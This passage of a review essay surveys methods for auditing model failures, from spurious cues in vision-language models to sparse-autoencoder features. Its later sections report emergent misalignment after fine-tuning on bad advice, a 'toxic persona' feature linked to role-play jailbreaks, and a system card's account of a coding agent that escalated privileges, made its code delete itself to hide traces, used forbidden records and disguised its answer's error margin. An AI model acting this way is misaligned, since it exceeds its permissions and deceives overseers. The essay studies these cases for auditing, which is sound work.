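These networks date from 2023 or earlier and choose from fixed lists of labels. Many newer models take an image and a question, and reply in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asks such models whether an object is in the picture and compares their answers across four groups of photographs: those with the object and a suspected cue, only the object, only the cue, and neither. The two groups without the cue serve as controls.

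SpurLens has GPT-4 propose things that often appear near the object. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how confidently it finds each cue, and the method compares the model's answers for the highest and lowest ranks. For the cue with the largest effect, the gap was often considerable:

- Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in empty streets as in random pictures without one.
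- GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on COCO objects was 88.0% with the cue and 67.6% without it.
- When the object was absent, GPT-4o-mini reported it 26 times as often if the cue was present. A ratio alone doesn't tell us how serious this is, since it could be a rise from 0.1% to 2.6% or from 1% to 26%.

Hosseini and colleagues found large effects in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. These results are weak evidence about the largest current models. The researchers also chose the cue with the largest gap and measured its effect on the same photographs, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, although the effects were larger than for a random baseline. The worst cue can differ between models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. For the same reason, the results show that newer models have this kind of weakness,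 but not that a particular failure in one model recurs in another.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) comes closer to testing transfer. It searches billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object but a conservative object detector finds none. When one picture misleads the model, DASH retrieves similar pictures, removes near-duplicates, and keeps those that also mislead it. Across 380 objects and three models, this produced more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. PaliGemma, for example, reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Augustin and colleagues report that these images also misled seven other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B.

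The errors recur on similar images, but less consistently than the clusters suggest, because DASH discards the similar images on which the model answered correctly. Johnson and colleagues' students had the same difficulty with slices that contained almost only errors. Estimating the error rate on bare mountainsides would require keeping all the retrieved images and comparing them with other landscapes.

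DASH also suggests that lists of plausible cues miss many failures. The method found about 7,500 clusters when it searched with queries written by a language model, and about 11,800 when it searched with artificial pictures optimised to mislead the particular model. One of the additional clusters contained pictures of beads that made PaliGemma report a leopard. GPT-4, whose suggestions SpurLens relies on, would probably not have listed beads as something often photographed with leopards.

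### Predicting errors before anyone sees them

A failure predictor has to judge each new prediction without knowing the correct label. This makes it the most direct test of an explanation, because even a convincing explanation of past errors isn't useful if it can't be used to identify new ones.

Networks are often confident when they are wrong, so their probabilities are an imperfect warning of errors. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) use several concepts for each class and rank them by how strongly an image activates them. Suppose a network labels a picture "waterbird", but the top-ranked concepts are webbed feet, forest and a short, thick bill. This mixed ranking gives the user a reason to doubt the label, and shows the source of the doubt, which the score for "waterbird" alone would not. Nguyen and colleagues report that their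 method reduces the false positive rate, the share of errors that pass as correct, by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9.0% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, replace the list of named concepts with a sparse autoencoder. They test it on CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with the class names:

1. The autoencoder turns CLIP's activations for each part of the image into 49,152 features.
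2. The method averages the features over the image and keeps the 300 largest.
3. A small network uses these to predict whether CLIP's answer is correct or, if not, whether the error occurred on an ordinary image, a corrupted one or one altered by an attacker.

Ma and colleagues train the autoencoder first, then the small network, then both together. They compare the result with two versions of Nguyen and colleagues' method and with two predictors, SSL and SuperMentor, that learn from examples of errors. Each cell of the next table gives, in per cent, the AUC for telling correct answers from errors, followed by the false positive rate when the predictor accepts 95% of the correct answers. The concept-ranking column shows the better of the two versions.

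| Dataset | Concept ranking | SSL | SuperMentor | FailSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 / 49.3 | 87.1 / 43.5 | 91.7 / 38.6 | 93.9 / 32.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 / 70.1 | 78.7 / 67.4 | 80.6 / 61.6 | 85.6 / 55.5 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 / 89.0 | 75.4 / 73.7 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 81.4 / 64.6 |

FailSAE has the best score everywhere, but it would miss most errors on ImageNet at this setting. If CLIP got 800 of 1,000 images right, FailSAE would flag about 71 of the 200 wrong answers, along with 40 of the 800 correct ones.

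The concept-ranking method was at a disadvantage because it follows fixed rules, while FailSAE learned from thousands of labelled errors, including ones caused by the same kinds of corruption and attack. SuperMentor is the fairer comparison, and FailSAE beats it by 2 to 5 points of AUC. The baselines don't include the probability that CLIP assigns to its own answer, which is the alternative that takes the least compute.

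The experiments also barely test unfamiliar conditions. Ma and colleagues corrupted the training images with noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours, and built the test set from other images by a similar process. The scores combine clean, corrupted and attacked images, and no test uses a type of corruption left out of training. On ImageNet, the AUC was between 70.5% and 75.0% for three other models, compared with 81.5% for the main one. Each model needs an autoencoder for its own activations, so the experiment shows that the method transfers to other models, but not that a particular diagnosis does.

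Much of FailSAE's success comes from adapting the features to the task. With an ordinary autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct activations, the AUC on ImageNet was 70.2%. A predictor trained directly on CLIP's activations reached 64.6%. The features are computed from those activations and can't contain more information, so they evidently make the information easier for this small network to use. But after joint training, the features represent what helps to predict errors, which may differ from the concepts an auditor would otherwise find in CLIP.

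To explain the errors, Ma and colleagues looked at the 1,000 features that were active most often. For correct answers, 703 of these were specific to a few classes, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images. The other features responded to many classes or to an image's style. Having fewer class-specific features is a general symptom of failure and doesn't describe one kind of input. This measure may also be misleading when CLIP relies on a shortcut. A feature for bird feeders would count as specific to "hummingbird", so CLIP could appear to have recognised a hummingbird in an image that shows only a feeder.

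### Interpretation as a prediction

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should routinely face this kind of test. It holds that knowing how a model works can tell us more than its accuracy does, provided that claims about how it works meet three standards. They must be falsifiable, reproducible across repeated analyses and small changes in the data, and able to predict what the model will do in cases nobody has examined.

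Their example is a translation system that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for every one of them may represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would mean that the system infers gender from the profession. More examples of the same kind can't show which concept the neuron represents, but a sentence about a female doctor can, because the neuron should be active for her only if it represents "doctor".

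The paper describes several obstacles. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. Several features can seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. A feature may also hold for only one kind of data. In one case, a sparse autoencoder's feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. To predict failures from the geometry of concept vectors, researchers must also first decide which quantity to use, such as the angle between two concepts.

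Lee, Liu and colleagues grade four families of methods by these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention weights | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

The grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the "yes" for the reproducibility of probes seems generous, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of the same image model changed greatly with the pictures used to define the concepts. PRIME examines tags and errors without looking inside the network, so it fits none of the four families, yet its descriptions passed a test of prediction on new images. An explanation of the network's internals should therefore have to predict something that descriptions like PRIME's don't.

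An auditor could write down this prediction about the bird feeder before collecting any pictures: "Adding a feeder to garden photographs without birds will make networks trained on ImageNet-1k answer 'hummingbird' at least 20 percentage points more often. Adding a birdhouse of the same size will have less than half that effect. Removing the feeder component from the activations will eliminate most of the increase." If the birdhouse has the same effect, the feature needs another name. If removing the component changes nothing, the auditor was right that the network would fail, but the network recognises feeders in some other way.

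## Does the method work on language models and image generators?

An auditor can test the prediction about bird feeders because "hummingbird" is the wrong answer for a garden without birds. But an image generator given the caption "a garden in summer" can draw a feeder or leave it out, and neither picture is wrong. A fault shows up only across many pictures, for instance if the generator hardly ever draws feeders although real photographs of gardens often contain them.

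Language models that write free text raise a similar problem, because someone has to define a failure before measuring how often it occurs, and the judge is often another language model. One piece of bad medical advice may be an ordinary mistake, but a model that recommends crimes after being trained on bad car-repair advice has acquired a general disposition. A model could also pursue an aim that none of its answers reveal.

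Concept analysis carries over most easily to text classifiers, because they still choose from a fixed list of labels.

### Ranking features by a text classifier's errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that links a classifier's internal features to its errors. The main example is a version of BERT, an older language model, that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes 768 activations for each token in the chosen layer. A sparse autoencoder converts these into 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active on any one token.

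SAEfarer counts a feature as present in an article if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, it takes the articles where the feature is present and tabulates the predicted labels against the true ones. A user can then rank the features by any kind of mistake. For technology articles that the model takes for business news, the score is

$$\frac{\text{articles with the feature, predicted Business, truly Sci/Tech}}{\text{all articles with the feature}}.$$

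The score doesn't depend on how many articles contain the feature. A feature found in 400 articles, 60 of them misclassified in this way, scores 15%. A feature found in 5 articles, 3 of them misclassified in this way, scores 60% and ranks higher, although it covers a twentieth as many errors. SAEfarer therefore also shows how common each feature is and lets the user filter the list.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour using the tool on the news classifier. They found the rankings helpful, but asked to see whole articles instead of short snippets. For some features with high error rates, they thought the model's errors were reasonable, and they couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model or the label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning, or did not respond when a student typed in similar text.

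The pilot tested whether people could use SAEfarer but did not check whether their diagnoses were correct. Like Barlow's rules for images, the rankings show only correlations. One could test a suspected cause by editing the articles.

### Testing shortcuts by editing the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use such edits and never look at the model's activations. Their main test case is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The pipeline has five steps:

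1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeats the check on held-back data.
3. Another test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. The classifier should choose that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
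4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits clearly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The second step measures association by the odds ratio, which is 2.86 for *never* and "contradiction" in MNLI, the training set. If a third of the pairs without *never* were contradictions (odds of 0.5), then 59% of the pairs with *never* would be contradictions (odds of 1.43).

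For example, in the pair "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop never opens before noon", the edit could change the second sentence to "The shop stays closed until noon", which still contradicts the first. If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the word *never* accounted for up to 25 percentage points. But the edit also introduced "closed", which may itself be a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that edits can't hold everything else fixed. When several patterns occur in one text, the method removes them together by default, so the measured change is an upper limit for each pattern.

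Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on MNLI. The edits confirmed nine as shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01 but no confirmed effect on either model. So a strong cue in the data is not always a shortcut in the model, and an auditor who looked only at the data would have reported this pattern.

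As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" are legitimate evidence of a positive review. The method confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test. This is some evidence that it avoids false alarms, but the control is easy to pass. An edit that keeps the review positive will probably replace "brilliant" with another word of praise, so the prediction should barely change even if the classifier relies entirely on such words.

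The patterns also helped repair the models. On HANS, a test set designed so that shared words mislead a classifier, the best of several repairs raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0%. For a classifier of toxic online comments, the method found patterns that covered six of the dataset's eight demographic identities, without using the identity labels. Deep feature reweighting with groups built from these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published figure of 70.1% for hand-labelled groups.

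With another repair method, UNMASK's groups did worse than groups based on single words, reaching 66.0% compared with 69.3%. The repaired classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments, but the result was lower because it missed more toxic comments about all eight identities.

UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code. It would miss a classifier's reliance on a condescending tone, whereas a sparse autoencoder might have a feature for that tone. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using SAEfarer to find the feature and edited texts to test it.

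### Concepts that image generators leave out

With no wrong labels to collect, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compare generated images with real ones. They define a conceptual blindspot as a concept that a generator produces much less or much more often than real images contain it. The comparison works as follows:

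1. Take 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web.
2. Give each caption to the generator, so that every real image has a generated counterpart.
3. Run both sets through the image model DINOv2, and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into 32,000 features.
4. Compare each feature's average activation in the two sets.

They used an archetypal sparse autoencoder, the more stable kind. With $\bar z_k^{\text{gen}}$ and $\bar z_k^{\text{real}}$ for the average activations of feature $k$, the score is

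$$\delta_k = \sigma\big(\bar z_k^{\text{gen}} - \bar z_k^{\text{real}}\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Suppose a concept averages 3.0 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones. Its score is $\sigma(-2.5) = 0.08$, so it is suppressed. But a concept that averages 0.5 in real images and 0 in generated ones scores 0.38. It doesn't count as a blindspot, even though the generator has dropped it completely, because the score measures the difference between the averages and not their ratio. Since activations can't be negative, a concept can be suppressed only if its average in real images is above about 2.2.

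The study compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, which are all older open image generators. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white areas of documents, and exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. All four failed to reproduce plain white on documents, even when the caption asked for it. Only Kandinsky left out pans. All four drew shadows under animals too dark and too often. The researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerated.

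The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's, although the study describes all four models as trained on LAION-5B. Many blindspots therefore depend on the model as well as the data. Rare concepts tended to have larger discrepancies than common ones, which suggests that more training examples of them might help, but nobody tested this by retraining a generator.

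A generator may be able to draw a concept that is missing from its images. If a photograph shows a feeder but its caption only mentions a garden, the caption doesn't tell the generator to include a feeder. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest differences between individual image pairs to vague captions. An auditor could check whether the caption or the generator is responsible by asking for the concept directly and having people count how often it appears. Plain white on documents is the more convincing example of a generator failure because the caption did mention it.

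Small differences between generated and real images can also indicate a problem. Some generated images matched the real ones almost perfectly, apparently because the model had memorised a common template, such as a product photo of clothing.

The exaggerated palm trees also matter for the ox audit, because a Stable Diffusion picture meant to show only a cart may contain palm trees.

### Features behind a harmful disposition

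Blindspots are gaps in what a generator produces, but a language model's more worrying fault may be a tendency that spreads beyond the tasks it was trained on. Earlier researchers found that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on code with security holes, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model.

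The OpenAI team first showed that the effect is not specific to code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the copy trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

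To measure the tendency, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely wishing for more power did not count. The failure rate therefore depends on this definition, unlike the error rate of a bird classifier.

They then compared the model before and after the extra training, a technique they call model diffing:

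1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. Run the original and the retrained model on the 44 questions, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original model with each one, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d_k$ to the activations: $a' = a + s\,d_k$.
4. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
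5. Steer the retrained models the other way, with a negative $s$, and see whether the misalignment decreases.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. The texts that activated it most were mainly toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and it also responded to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving the model a role. Most of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm or fiction. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

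The second result is the stronger evidence because it tests the ten features on the retrained models, whereas the researchers selected them by their effect on the original model. Among 1,000 candidates, some would disturb the original model in the right way by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many kinds of character, and that further training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely. Some reasoning models trained to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which fits this account.

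The features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any retrained model, so the toxic persona feature explains only part of the misbehaviour.

### Can the feature serve as an early warning?

Among the models trained on purely correct or purely incorrect data, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from the others. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment became measurable once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

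This could be useful for checking training data, but it makes a warning from the feature harder to interpret. A threshold low enough to catch the 5% mixture will flag a model that gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. That is a false alarm unless the model misbehaves elsewhere. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. In that case the warning was justified, because the model had become more deceptive in other tests even though it scored 0% on the 44 questions.

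Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Neither repair required the feature, so in this experiment, locating the cause helped to explain and detect the fault but was not necessary to remove it.

Later work supports the main finding in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar comparison to four models with public weights. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and role-playing jailbreaks, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models back to nearly normal.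 The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, because studies that start from a model already known to be misaligned may find directions that only describe the result of the training. It then compares the effects of these directions with those of a matching set of random directions. The paper argues that this control is essential because features overlap, so even a random change may disturb several of them.

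Wang and colleagues also point out that their own case was favourable. They knew which behaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke and grade, and they could compare the model with a version from before a short period of training. They cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues for the situation of an auditor who suspects a hidden aim and may have none of these advantages. As a partial test, Wang and colleagues ranked the features using only the training examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Someone could have found them by reading through that list, but would still have needed some misbehaviour to measure to test what the features do.

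### Faults reported from inside a deployed model

Developers have begun to publish such inspections in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines cases in which the model took reckless actions while working as a programming agent. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language.

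In one case, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it should not have had. It made the code delete itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while it wrote and ran the code. The comment is technically plausible, so these features provide evidence of possible concealment that the comment alone does not.

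In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but a search that was too broad returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have spotted this cover-up without access to the activations.

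Anthropic says it saw cover-ups only in a few rare cases and not in the final version. In a later card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports reckless actions, and evidence from the model's internals that it represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

Such examples show which features were active, but not that they caused the action. To test for causes, the researchers cut off real programming sessions just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had an earlier version of the model continue while they steered it. Steering towards calm or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or towards a cautious, perfectionist character had the opposite effect. An auditor relying on the features' names would probably have expected frustration to make destructive actions more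 likely.

The sign of an effect can also depend on the strength of the steering. In a session where the model searched a computer's memory for passwords, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" greatly reduced the search because the model began to refuse. Weakening the feature reduced it too, but then the model simply used ordinary means. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it:

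| Steering strength | Rate of the bad action (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10% |
| 0 | 40% |
| +1 | 60% |
| +2 | 15% |

An auditor who tests only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion, because the feature appears to promote the action at +1 and prevent it at +2. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and that the representation of wrongness leads to a refusal once it is strong enough. Derivatives like TCAV's measure the effect of only very small changes, so they can't reveal this kind of reversal.

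The researchers had less success explaining how training had changed the rates of misbehaviour. The effects of individual features changed during training, and a feature's effect had no clear relation to how much more active it became. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour worked better, because it found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour.

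Internal inspection was more useful for detecting when a model represents its situation as a test. This problem affects every behavioural test, because such a model may behave better than it would in normal use. In simulated audits that did not mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it represented them as an evaluation, and in most of these the text did not mention being evaluated. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. These figures rely on descriptions from the activation verbalizer, so errors in those descriptions would affect them.

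### Do simpler probes do as well?

Training a sparse autoencoder for a large model and interpreting its features is a lot of work, so it should find things that easier methods miss. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with easier methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, the researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. One kind of probe used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The others, including ordinary logistic regression, used the activations directly.

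To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. The autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The probes did not help when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong.

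Some earlier work had found an advantage for sparse autoencoders when a probe could use all the tokens of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this depends on what the baseline is allowed to do:

| Comparison | Tasks on which the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| both use the last token | 2.2% |
| only the autoencoder probe uses all tokens | 19.6% |
| both can use all tokens | 8.7% |

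The features also generalised worse to new kinds of text. One that seemed to represent "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who saw it labelled "mentions of living rooms" would have expected it to work in both languages. FailSAE's results on image models were more favourable, but its features helped most after further training on the task.

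The most relevant result for diagnosis comes from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, which a feature that mainly responded to full stops could tell apart with an AUC of 0.82. This revealed a shortcut in the data, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues applied a logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. They conclude that this simple method could have found the same shortcut.

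A simple probe could have revealed the same evidence, but the researchers looked at the probe's output after the autoencoder had shown them what to expect. This shows that the probe contains the evidence, but not that someone without the hint would have noticed it. They also acknowledge that a probe gives only one direction per task, while an autoencoder can separate several independent cues.

*Position* bases its reply on a similar distinction. It accepts that sparse autoencoders do worse when the concept is known in advance, as in the 113 tasks, and cites a study in which asking a language model to include a concept worked better than steering with a feature. But an auditor looking for failure modes often doesn't know the concept yet, and a long list of features gives her candidates. An unreliable feature does less harm here, because once she has the idea "ends with a full stop", she can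 count full stops in the texts without the feature.

This is a good reason to use autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show that their hypotheses are better than those from other methods. UNMASK gets its hypotheses from a language model that reads the data but has no access to the classifier's activations. *Position* cites a study in which autoencoder features produced more useful hypotheses about text data than prompting a language model did. However, that study looked for patterns in the data, such as which headlines attract readers, not for faults in a model.

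Anthropic has invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and similar tools, but it describes their output as hard to read. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that these tools have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". The paper presents a way to turn activations into text. Such descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but their errors can also be more convincing, so they need the same tests.

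A direct comparison would start with classifiers that have different planted shortcuts, including some that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a condescending tone. One group of auditors would get autoencoder features, another would get simple probes with the texts that activate them most, and a third would get only the data and a language model. No group would know the shortcuts, and all would have the same number of hours. Each group's score would be the number of shortcuts it names correctly and confirms with edited texts, minus a penalty for false alarms.
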